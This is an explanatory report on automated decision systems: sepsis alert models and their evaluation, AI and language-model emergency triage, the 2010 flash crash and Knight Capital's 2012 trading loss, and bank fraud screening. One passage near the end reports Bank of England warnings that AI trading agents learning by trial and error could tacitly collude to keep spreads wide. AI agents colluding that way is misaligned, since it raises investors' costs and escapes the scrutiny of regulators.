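Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, examined 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals where the new version ran without showing staff its scores, so the alerts could not influence their decisions. The model performed well when judged once per patient, with an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. When its predictions were judged hour by hour, the AUC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. When the researchers simulated muting alerts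 for eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.53, close to chance.

The once-per-patient method makes the alerts look more accurate because it uses hindsight. For a patient who develops sepsis, it takes the highest score from the eight hours before onset, a period that a nurse on the ward could not identify at the time, and ignores any earlier false alert. For everyone else, it takes the highest score of the whole stay. Patients without sepsis also went home much sooner, typically after about five hours compared with nearly seven days, which left less time for false alerts.

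Muting did damage because many alerts came too early. In the first two hours, 13.6% of predictions crossed the threshold, compared with 2–3% later. Patients who eventually developed sepsis often set off a false alarm early, which muted the alerts that would have come just before the sepsis began.

The figure of 0.53 probably understates how well the model would perform at a hospital that had retrained it. Tuttle and colleagues used the standard version, and they cite another study in which a retrained one reached 0.84 even when judged prediction by prediction. The four-site study also found higher figures than theirs, 0.75 to 0.85 over 12 hours. Still, the result is a good reason for a hospital to test its muting rule along with its model, because the rule determines which scores the staff see.

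### What staff do with the alerts

Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023, according to figures cited in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. Alert fatigue is the obvious explanation, though the commentary also cites workload as a cause.

Staff responded very differently to the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed with nurses and intensive-care doctors. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022) describes its use at five hospitals. It raised 31,591 alerts in 469,419 encounters, about 7%, compared with 18% for Epic's first model at Michigan. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, and for 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated, and the system flagged 82% of sepsis cases.

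Some of TREWS's precision came from delaying the alert. In the version the paper examines, the developers had followed clinicians' advice to wait until the patient showed some sign of organ dysfunction, which gave staff fewer false alarms but also less warning. The two systems also differ in their training data and in how much support the hospitals gave them, so it is hard to say how much of the better response came from accuracy alone.

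### Whether alerts save lives

The best-known evidence of benefit comes from TREWS. Roy Adams and colleagues studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics (summarised in Medical Xpress, 2022). They compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with those whose alert wasn't confirmed in that time. After adjusting for how ill the patients were, they found that the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower in the group with confirmed alerts. Among patients whom the system had also marked as high-risk, the difference was 4.5 points.

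Every patient in this comparison had an alert, so the study compared prompt responses with slow ones and did not test whether patients do better with the system than without it. The two groups may also have differed in ways the records do not show. Clinicians probably confirm an alert faster when the case is clear-cut or the ward is quiet, and those patients might do better anyway. Several authors also disclosed financial ties to Bayesian Health, which sells the system.

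Kim and colleagues pooled 22 studies of sepsis alerts in emergency departments, with 19,580 patients. In the 18 studies that reported deaths, the relative risk of dying with an alert system was 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.91). If 14 in 100 patients would otherwise have died, the average rate in these studies, that would mean about 11 deaths instead.

Only one of the 22 studies was a randomised trial. Most of the others compared patients before and after a hospital introduced alerts, and hospitals often made other changes at the same time, such as training staff or setting up a treatment protocol. Alerts can also lead staff to record milder cases as sepsis, which lowers the death rate among patients diagnosed with sepsis even if no lives are saved.

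Ten of the studies used manual alerts, such as an announcement in the department, so the pooled result is only partly about software. The electronic systems had a relative risk of 0.78 and the manual ones 0.86, but the confidence intervals overlap so much that this is weak evidence for preferring software. Kim and colleagues mention two earlier meta-analyses that also covered other wards. One found 29% fewer deaths, and the other found no significant reduction.

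Randomised evidence supports the more modest claim that alerts speed up treatment. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) describes a trial in Thailand in which 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% under usual care. The gap had narrowed to 5.5 points by three hours. Faster antibiotics probably save some lives, but treating eight more patients in a hundred within the hour would be unlikely to cut deaths by a fifth. Only three of the 11 studies in the review examined results in actual care.

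### What a triage tool does

Triage means ranking patients by urgency, which a nurse usually does soon after they arrive. Two widely used systems sort patients into five levels. The Emergency Severity Index (ESI) combines urgency with the number of tests and treatments a patient will probably need, and the Manchester Triage System uses a flowchart for each type of complaint. Giving a patient too low a priority (under-triage) can delay urgent treatment, while giving too high a priority (over-triage) uses up beds and staff that others need.

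*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool of this kind in three US emergency departments. It uses the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, existing medical problems and means of arrival to estimate the probability of three outcomes: death in hospital or intensive care, emergency surgery, and admission. If the probability of either of the first two is high enough, the tool recommends triage level 1 or 2, the most urgent. Otherwise it recommends level 3, 4 or 5 based on the probability of admission. The recommendation appears within seconds, with reasons, and the nurse may choose a different level.

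Evidence on such tools was still thin in mid-2025. In *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, Abdalhalim, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found only six studies that met their criteria. In the largest, with 22,272 patients in China, machine learning reduced the share of patients given the wrong priority from 1.2% to 0.9%. In a German study of 378 patients, a symptom-checking app rated 8.9% as less urgent than they were. None of the six studies directly measured whether nurses accepted the advice.

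### The Istanbul study

A study from a busy public hospital in Istanbul appears to offer much stronger evidence. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) covers 18,000 adults, assigned in equal groups to ESI, the Manchester system or Infermedica, a commercial AI tool. Nurses entered each patient's age, sex, medical history and one to three symptoms into Infermedica, sometimes with vital signs, and the tool returned a risk score and a suggested category. The odds of dying in the emergency department were 61% lower with Infermedica than with the Manchester system (odds ratio 0.39, 95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.47).

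| | Infermedica | ESI | Manchester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait (minutes) | 15 | 25 | 35 |
| Complications | 4.4% | 7.2% | 10.3% |
| Patients in the "poor" risk group | 9.9% | 10.2% | 20.0% |
| Average satisfaction (out of 10) | 9 | 8 | 7 |

The mortality result is not credible. The width of a confidence interval for an odds ratio depends mainly on the number of deaths in the two groups, *a* and *b*:

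standard error of ln(odds ratio) ≈ √(1/a + 1/b)

The published interval implies a standard error of about 0.098. With the odds ratio of 0.39, that implies roughly 150 deaths among the 6,000 Infermedica patients and 380 among the 6,000 Manchester patients. More than 6% of the Manchester group would have died, even though the study excluded anyone who had unstable vital signs or needed immediate life-saving treatment. In the four US health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, between 0.4% and 1.6% of patients, including the sickest, died during their hospital stay.

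The tool also had no obvious way to produce such an effect, because it only shortened the average wait by 20 minutes for patients whom staff had already judged stable enough to wait.

Other results raise doubts about the data as a whole. Boğa sorted patients into risk groups by a clinical standard that was supposed to be the same for all three systems. With random assignment, the groups should have had similar shares of "poor" risk patients, but the Manchester group had twice as many as the Infermedica group. Either the groups differed from the start or the triage method affected the rating.

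Reviewers checked 300 charts per group for triage errors, and the paper gives Infermedica's error rate as 0.93%, which would be 2.8 charts. The satisfaction table covers all 18,000 patients, although only 12,800 answered the survey. In each group, the satisfaction scores span just three points, such as 8 to 10. Their standard deviation is 0.81 or 0.82, which is what three equally common scores would produce.

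The paper describes the study as randomised in some places and observational in others, and warns against drawing causal conclusions. The ethics committee approved the study in June 2025, seven months after data collection ended. Unless independent researchers can check the original records, the study should not count as evidence that AI triage saves lives.

### Language models on 39,375 Greek patients

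General-purpose language models can also assign triage levels. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the records of 39,375 patients from a university hospital in Thessaloniki. The records contained each patient's age and symptoms, and usually the vital signs. The researchers asked for an ESI level, a clinic referral and a prediction of whether the patient needed admission, then compared the answers with the hospital doctors' decisions.

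Weighted kappa measured how well the models agreed with the doctors on urgency. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it penalises large disagreements more than small ones. DeepSeek v3.1 scored 0.467 and Gemini 2.5 0.465, both moderate. GPT-5 in its quick "Instant" mode scored lowest, at 0.176. DeepSeek chose the same level as the doctors for 59% of patients, and on average all seven models rated patients as more urgent than the doctors had.

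The models made different kinds of mistakes about admission. Claude Sonnet 4 identified about 75% of the patients whom the doctors had admitted and wrongly recommended admission for about 24% of the others. Qwen 3 identified 79% of the admitted patients but wrongly recommended admission for 43% of the others. GPT-5 Instant identified fewer than a quarter of the admitted patients, so a department that relied on it could have sent home many patients who needed admission. The model that was best at choosing a clinic did well with eye complaints and children, but poorly at recognising which patients belonged in the "shock room", where the most critical patients are treated.

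The study treats the doctors' decisions as correct, so it would have marked a model down for spotting something they had missed. All seven models date from 2025 and had no medical fine-tuning, so newer or specialised ones may do better. The results do show that two models with similar overall scores can make opposite kinds of error, and a hospital would need to know which kind a model tends to make before using it.

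### Shorter stays at three US hospitals

The US tool has the most evidence from routine use. Levin and colleagues compared 170,723 visits from the 180 days before and after each department introduced it. The share of patients in the two least urgent levels rose from 24% to 35%, so more people could go to fast-track areas that treat minor problems quickly. The median stay fell by 19 minutes, from 311 to 292, and the researchers attribute about 16 of those minutes to the tool. The departments also handled 9.6% more visits without adding staff or space.

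Levin works for Danaher Diagnostics, and the paper also lists an affiliation with Radiometer, another medical technology company. The study had no comparison group, and the departments introduced the tool between May 2021 and April 2023, when the pandemic was still affecting how many people came to hospital and why. The researchers adjusted for known differences but acknowledge that others may remain.

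Their paper is mainly about money. Revenue rose by $15.4 million, and the researchers estimate that $12.6 million of that was extra operating margin, because most of a department's costs stay the same when it treats more people. An accounting method that assumes a fixed cost per visit puts the gain at only $0.9 million. Under the first method, a full department could pay up to $66 per visit for a tool that made it 5% more efficient and still break even. A hospital can therefore have good financial reasons to buy a triage tool without any evidence that it improves patients' health.

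Shorter stays are good for patients if the tool moved the right people to the fast track, but they would partly reflect under-triage if some of those people needed more urgent care. A hospital can find out only by checking how many of the patients it placed in the lower triage levels later needed surgery or intensive care.

### Who gets too low a priority

Under-triage affects some groups of patients more than others, even without AI. Nedos and colleagues cite US studies in which Black and Hispanic patients often received less urgent triage scores than White patients. A model that learns from past triage decisions is likely to repeat that pattern. Predicting outcomes instead, as the US tool does, should help but may not remove the problem, because one of the outcomes is admission, which a doctor decides. The Greek hospital did not record ethnicity, so the researchers could not test the language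 models for this bias.

For sepsis, the clearest differences are by age. In the Boston study, Epic's new model caught 67% of cases among patients over 69, but only 35% among those under 34. Its sensitivity was similar for White, Black and Asian patients, at 59–63%. The higher sensitivity in older patients came with more false alarms, since the model flagged about a third of those without sepsis. Only 0.7% of young patients' hospitalisations in that study involved sepsis, so a single threshold can look acceptable overall while missing most of the young patients who have it.

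A nurse or doctor can correct a score that is too low, but only if something prompts them to look again. An alert draws attention to the patient, but a low score gives busy staff a reason to attend to other patients. Laboratory experiments with emergency clinicians have tested how often they catch such errors. A hospital that reviews only its alerts will learn about its false alarms but very little about the patients it missed.

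## Automated trading: the crash of May 2010 and Knight Capital

In automated trading, computer programs buy and sell shares and other financial assets, choosing the time, size and price of each order without asking a person. By 2010, programs did much of the trading in US markets, usually faster and more cheaply than people could. Two failures are unusually well documented. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, and on 1 August 2012, a faulty program cost the broker Knight Capital more than $460 million.

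### Orders, market makers and speed

A trader who wants to trade at once sends a market order, which trades at the best price available. A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept, and it waits in the exchange's order book until somebody agrees to that price. Market makers keep limit orders both to buy and to sell, for example offering to buy a share at $10.00 and to sell it at $10.02. They earn the two-cent gap (the spread) for being ready to trade when others want to. They also try to hold few shares, because a fall in the price could cost them far more than they earn from the spread.

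Many exchanges fill the best-priced orders first and, among orders at the same price, the earliest, so speed is valuable. Suppose news raises the value of the share to $10.10. Anyone who buys at the market maker's old price of $10.02 gains eight cents a share, so other traders race to accept the offer before the market maker can cancel it. If the market maker is one of ten equally fast firms in the race, it loses nine times out of ten.

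No person can trade as fast as a machine, and firms pay a great deal to be the fastest. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) mentions a private $300 million cable project from 2010 that cut the round trip for a message between Chicago and New York from about 16 milliseconds to 13.

In trading, how long a firm has to decide depends on its rivals, rather than on a patient's body as in a cardiac arrest. Investors gain almost nothing if a firm reacts to news in 5 milliseconds instead of 10, but a firm that is always slower than its competitors will keep losing money to them. In the speed formula, the value of the right action, V, drops to zero as soon as somebody else has taken that action.

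A few firms do much of this trading. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. One contract was worth about $50,000 in May 2010. They classed 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders. Over three ordinary days, these 16 accounts did 34% of the trading, and each traded about 30 times as often as a typical slower market maker. None had a duty to keep trading if prices fell.

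### The sell program of 6 May 2010

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated the crash together. Their joint findings are dated 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

Prices were already swinging that afternoon, and the order books were thin. At 2:32 p.m. in New York a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program with a simple rule:

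contracts to sell = 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute

The company set no minimum price and no minimum duration for the sale. Linking sales to volume is a common way to sell a large amount discreetly, since heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers. On 6 May there was heavy trading without plenty of buyers. High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts and, because they keep their holdings small, soon resold them, often to one another. According to the joint report, in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

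Every resale counted as volume. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program's target was to sell 1,800. If traders resold the same contracts and volume reached 40,000, the target rose to 3,600, although no new buyer had appeared. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, an average of about 2,700 a minute. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the order book, less than 1% of that morning's level.

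At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the E-mini trades, stopped trading for five seconds. The safeguard is meant to interrupt cascades of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level. It halts trading when these orders would push the E-mini more than six index points, roughly half a per cent, beyond the last acceptable price. During the halt traders can enter, change and cancel orders, and trading then reopens with an auction.

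Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with giving traders a chance to supply the missing buy orders. The company was praising its own safeguard, but the timing supports its claim. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were recovering, so the market could absorb its sales once enough buy orders were waiting. Few people can study a collapsing market and decide what to do in five seconds, so programs probably entered most of those orders.

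### Shares at a penny and cancelled trades

Many individual shares were still falling. The joint report describes trading firms whose programs shut down automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could check the data and decide whether to continue. This was a sensible precaution for each firm, but when many firms did it at once, they removed most of the remaining buyers.

Some sell orders were then matched with "stub quotes", which market makers had posted at absurd prices, such as a penny a share, only because they were required to quote some price. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at least 60% away from the securities' 2:40 prices. Many came from small investors whose stop orders had turned into sales at whatever price was available. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell nearly 1,000 points in minutes,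 according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. By 3:08 most prices were close to where they had started.

The exchanges later cancelled trades made at least 60% away from the 2:40 p.m. price. They chose that cut-off after the event, and an investor who had sold at 59% below the 2:40 price did not get the shares back. CME Group called for an end to stub quotes and for uniform rules, set in advance, on cancelling trades.

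### The dispute over causes

The seller was Waddell & Reed, a US fund manager. It denied causing the crash, and FOW reports that its orders made up only about 1% of the day's volume. But share of volume is a poor measure here, because fast traders can buy and sell the same contract many times. The number of contracts traders were willing to keep is more useful. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders and slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts on any of the four days in the study. The fund wanted to sell more than twelve times that number, so other buyers had to take the rest, and they wanted a lower price.

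It is harder to say whether high-frequency traders made the fall worse. To find out whether they behaved differently during the crash, Kirilenko and colleagues fitted this equation to second-by-second data:

Δyₜ = α + φΔyₜ₋₁ + δyₜ₋₁ + Σ βᵢ(Δpₜ₋ᵢ / 0.25) + εₜ

Here *y* is the group's holdings, *p* is the price, and Δ means the change over one second. The sum covers the current second and the previous 20, and each β measures how strongly holdings respond to a price move *i* seconds earlier. Price moves are counted in steps of 0.25 points, the smallest permitted. The φ term accounts for the group's own recent trading, the δ term accounts for its tendency to return to small holdings, α is a constant, and ε is the unexplained remainder.

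High-frequency traders tended to buy as the price rose and for a few seconds afterwards, then to sell. They kept to this pattern when prices collapsed, while the slower market makers changed theirs. But the same behaviour can do more damage in a thin market. Just before the trading pause, high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier, as prices fell sharply. The researchers do not claim that either caused the other, because holdings and prices affect each other.

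Their paper also supports the official account less strongly than it may seem to, because the joint report relied partly on an early version of it, and all four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

The crash has several rival explanations. Menkveld and Yueshen argue that the usual link between the E-mini and a fund tracking the same index may have broken down, which would have kept away traders who normally buy one and sell the other. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found signs of abnormal order flow hours before the crash. The data firm Nanex argued that the fund selling E-minis never sent orders designed to trade immediately, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were market orders, which do trade immediately. In 2015 US authorities also charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large sell orders he intended to cancel, a practice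 called spoofing, and alleged that these orders had contributed to the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing the next year.

Several of these explanations could be true together. The fund's order was large enough to start a steep fall in an already thin market, but it is much less certain that the same order would have caused a crash on a calmer day.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

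Knight Capital's failure had a simpler cause. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The fault was in a program that split customers' orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces it back nine years. Knight accepted the SEC's order in a settlement, without admitting or denying most of its findings.

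In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to detect when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without checking whether Power Peg still worked. The mistake did no harm for seven years because nothing activated the code.

In July 2012 Knight prepared for the New York Stock Exchange's new scheme for small investors. Its developers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on, a yes-or-no marker on each order. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Knight had no rule requiring a second technician to check, and nobody noticed the mistake.

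When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it had no working counter. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this on.

The program turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by over 10%, so some other investors got better prices than they otherwise would have, and some got worse.

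### What Knight's staff could see

From 8:01 a.m., Knight's system sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the program and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not usually read them when they arrived. Staff could have used the almost hour and a half before the market opened at 9:30 to find the missing code, while no money was yet at risk.

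After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building in an account that Knight used for trades its systems could not match to a customer's order. Their monitoring screen did not display the account's $2 million limit, gave no automatic warning and lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account also collected trades from other sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new trades were coming from.

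Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, reaching about $6.65 billion. If they had all passed through that account at a steady rate, an automatic stop at $2 million would have ended the episode in under a second.

Knight's technicians searched for the fault while the program kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Incoming orders then activated the old Power Peg code on those servers too, which made the problem worse.

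Knight's losses built up over 45 minutes, so its staff had far more time to react than a pilot, who has a second or two when an engine fails on take-off. The firm was losing an average of about $10 million a minute, so disconnecting a program that might be faulty was clearly worth the lost business. But Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a program that staff did not yet understand, so they tried to understand it first.

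### Limits, pauses and kill switches

Knight was already subject to a US rule meant to prevent this kind of accident. The market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to have controls that block orders with a mistaken price or size, duplicate orders, and orders that would take the firm or a customer past a preset financial limit. The broker must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

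In its reviews, Knight mostly listed its controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the program that sent its orders malfunctioned. Because of an unnoticed drafting mistake, the chief executive's certificate for 2012 stated only that the firm had "processes" for complying. The firm had also missed a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk used leftover test data to set its prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but did not look for similar ones elsewhere. It paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule (SEC, 2013).

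The main US controls work at different points:

| Control | Who applies it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limits | The broker | Block a mistaken order, or one that would exceed a financial limit, before it reaches the market |
| Price bands | The exchanges | Prevent trades too far from a share's recent average price (5% for most large companies during most of the day), and pause trading for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds |
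| Market-wide circuit breaker | The exchanges | Usually halts all share trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 has fallen 7% since the previous day's close, and again at 13%; a 20% fall ends trading for the day |
| Kill switch | The broker or an exchange | Cancels a firm's waiting orders and blocks new ones |

The US had a market-wide circuit breaker in 2010, but it triggered only after a 10% fall in the Dow, and the crash stopped just short of that. The exchanges introduced the price bands and the lower thresholds afterwards. Price bands would have prevented the penny trades of 2010, but would have helped Knight much less, because it lost most of its money on trades at fairly normal prices. Knight needed a pre-trade limit, or a kill switch and clear instructions to use it.

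The European Union has had detailed rules for trading algorithms since January 2018, under the MiFID II law. Firms must test their algorithms, set pre-trade limits and monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. They must also be able to cancel all their waiting orders immediately. Exchanges must be able to halt trading when prices move sharply. A firm whose algorithm acts as a market maker must commit to quoting prices for a set part of the day, but exceptional conditions, which may well include a crash, can release it from this duty.

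Pauses can also make a fall worse if traders rush to sell before the market shuts. China introduced a circuit breaker in January 2016 that paused trading after a 5% fall and ended it for the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market early on two of its first four days, the second time after less than half an hour of trading, and regulators then suspended it. The two thresholds were so close together that anyone who had not sold by the first pause had good reason to sell quickly once trading resumed. The five-second pause in Chicago gave traders no such reason, because they knew they could trade again almost at once.

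### Auctions every tenth of a second

These controls limit the damage that fast programs can do, but firms still have to be fast to compete. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) propose frequent batch auctions to end this race for speed. An exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them all at a single price, instead of handling each one as it arrives.

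A small advantage in speed would then rarely matter. If one firm is faster than another by δ and the exchange holds an auction every τ, the faster firm benefits only from news that arrives in the last δ before an auction, which is a fraction δ/τ of all news. For a firm that is a tenth of a millisecond faster, with auctions every 100 milliseconds, this is one case in a thousand. Even then, fast firms trying to buy the market maker's underpriced shares would have to bid against one another. Their bids would push the price up towards $10.10 in the earlier example, so the market maker would lose little. Market makers who faced less of this risk could offer investors a narrower spread.

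Budish and colleagues argue that ordinary competition does not solve the problem. They compared prices for the E-mini and a fund that follows the same index. The two move together over minutes, but over a few milliseconds one often lags behind the other, and the fastest trader can profit from the difference. As firms spent heavily on speed, the typical duration of these opportunities fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the profit from each one hardly changed.

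In a letter to the CFTC, Budish, Cramton and Shim add that continuous trading assumes infinitely fast computers, and that batching would make small flash crashes less likely by leaving more orders in the book. This benefit is less certain, because a fund selling 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes would put just as much pressure on a series of auctions, and fast traders might be no more willing to hold the contracts.

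Romero notes that defenders of high-frequency trading argue that it makes markets more efficient and makes it easier to buy and sell. Automation may well have done both compared with human market makers, but that does not show that investors gain from saving the last few milliseconds. Getting exchanges to adopt auctions is a more serious problem. If only one exchange switched, its prices would be up to a tenth of a second out of date compared with its rivals', and it might lose business to them. Exchanges also earn money by selling fast connections, so they have a reason to keep the race for speed going.

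Batch auctions held every tenth of a second would not return decisions to people, because that is too short a time for a person to react. Auctions every few minutes would give people time, but investors would have to wait to trade and would carry more risk in the meantime.

### AI models and trading agents

The fund's program in 2010 followed a rule that was easy to understand. Trading firms are now adopting models that learn strategies from data, and AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Central banks are mainly concerned that many firms will use similar systems. In its April 2025 *Financial Stability in Focus*, the Bank of England accepted that AI could make markets more efficient but warned that it could also lead firms to take similar positions and act alike under stress. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised a similar concern in November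 2026 about traders who rely on a small group of models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

A standard formula from statistics shows why similarity matters. Suppose *N* firms each place a net order of typical size σ (its standard deviation), and the correlation between any two firms' orders is ρ. The typical size of their combined order is

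σ × √(N × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ))

If 100 firms each typically order 100 contracts and act independently, their combined order is typically 1,000 contracts. It rises to about 3,300 if the correlation between their orders is 0.1, and to about 7,100 if it is 0.5. The last figure is more than all the fast traders and market makers in the E-mini together were willing to hold in May 2010, even though no single firm has placed an unusually large order.

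Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has also warned of collusion between trading agents, as Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. Agents that learn by trial and error could learn to keep spreads wide, which is profitable as long as nobody undercuts them. Investors would then pay more, and regulators might find no agreement between the firms to prosecute.

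So far these are mostly warnings about the future. The committee, which monitors threats to the UK financial system as a whole, concluded that firms were not yet using such AI in a way that posed a systemic risk. But it expected the risks to grow, "potentially rapidly", and asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026). Members of Parliament had accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank disagreed, and Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) describes its plans for simulations that focus on herding, where many agents make the same trade at once. These can show how herding might start, but their results will depend on how closely the simulated agents resemble those that firms use.

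By June, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, was suggesting that trading agents might need new regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). The committee returned to the subject in November and examined how agents at different institutions might respond to similar information (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*).

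Existing rules cover part of the problem. A broker's pre-trade limits apply to an AI agent's orders like any others, and would stop a single agent that behaved as Knight's program did. They would not stop a hundred agents from selling at once if each stayed within its limit. Circuit breakers would still halt the market, but a pause helps only if somebody uses it to place buy orders. If most firms' agents rely on similar models and draw the same conclusion from the same news, trading could resume with as few buyers as before.

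## Banks' automated payment blocks and credit scores

Banks use software to judge whether a payment is fraudulent and whether an applicant will repay a loan. Fraud screening has to be quick because stolen money is hard to recover once it has left the account. Loan applicants can usually wait a day or two, so banks automate lending mainly because examining every application carefully would take too many people. A mistake in either judgment can leave a customer unable to pay the rent or buy a car. Data protection law in the EU and the UK gives customers some rights against automated decisions.

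### How a bank screens a payment

When a customer makes a payment, the bank's software compares it with what the bank knows about the account. Typical inputs are the amount, the time, the device, whether the customer has paid this recipient before, and whether anyone has reported the recipient's account. A model trained on past legitimate and fraudulent payments uses these inputs to score the risk of fraud. The payment goes through if the score is low, but at higher scores the software may ask the customer to confirm their identity, hold the payment for staff to review, refuse it, or freeze the account.

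Unauthorised fraud is when a criminal uses a stolen card or password. In authorised fraud, the criminal tricks the customer into sending the money. This is harder for software to spot, because the customer is making the payment from their own phone.

The bank has to choose the score at which it stops a payment. Let *p* be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, *L* the loss if the bank lets a fraudulent payment through, and *c* the cost of stopping an honest one. Stopping the payment is the better choice when

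p > c / (c + L)

Suppose the loss from a fraudulent payment is £315, roughly the average per UK fraud case in 2025, and stopping an honest payment costs the bank £5 in staff time. The bank should then stop any payment with more than a 1.6% chance of being fraudulent, even though about 98 in 100 payments near that threshold are honest. Adding £45 for the customer's trouble raises the threshold to about 14%. A bank that pays for fraud but not for its customers' trouble therefore has a reason to stop too many payments. That reason has been stronger since October 2024, when British banks began having to refund most victims of authorised fraud.

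### Ten seconds in the EU, several days in the UK

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) covers instant transfers in euros. According to the European Parliament's *Ensuring euro money transfers arrive within ten seconds*, the money must reach the recipient within ten seconds, at any hour of any day, and the payer must learn within ten seconds whether it has arrived. Messages between the banks take up some of that time. The rest is too short for an employee to open the case and study the account, let alone telephone the customer, so software has to accept or reject the payment.

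The regulation moves some checks outside the ten seconds. Banks must compare the recipient's name with the account number before the customer authorises the transfer, and they check their customers against EU sanctions lists at least once a day instead of during each transfer. Neither check can detect whether a fraudster has persuaded the customer to pay.

British payments also usually arrive within seconds, but banks normally have until the end of the next business day to credit the recipient. Since 30 October 2024, a bank that has reasonable grounds by that deadline to suspect fraud or dishonesty by a third party may take up to three more days (FIN, *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October*, 2024). The delay must last no longer than the bank needs to decide whether to make the payment. The bank must tell the payer about the delay and is liable for any interest and charges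 it causes. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British banks, has issued guidance on what counts as reasonable grounds and how banks should use the extra time (*FG24/6*).

The British rule lets a bank hold a payment before deciding whether to send it. Software can stop the money immediately, before it reaches a criminal, and a person can then call the customer and make the final decision. If the software was wrong, the payment is delayed rather than refused. A delay can still do serious harm. For instance, a customer whose deposit on a house is held up could lose the house, and compensation for interest and charges would not replace it.

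### How many honest customers a good system stops

Suppose a large bank handles 10 million payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. The table shows three possible settings for its software. All the figures are assumptions. Settings that raise fewer false alarms also catch less fraud.

| Honest payments wrongly stopped | Fraudulent payments caught | Honest payments stopped per day | Stopped payments that are fraudulent |
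|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 850 | 99,990 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 700 | 9,999 | 6.5% |
| 0.01% | 450 | 1,000 | 31% |

With the middle setting, the software correctly allows 99.9% of honest payments, but about 14 of every 15 payments it stops are honest. If false alarms are random, a customer who makes one payment a day has a 31% chance of at least one wrongful block in a year. They probably are not random, because customers who have just moved abroad or who send money to relatives overseas will repeatedly make payments that the software rates as unusual.

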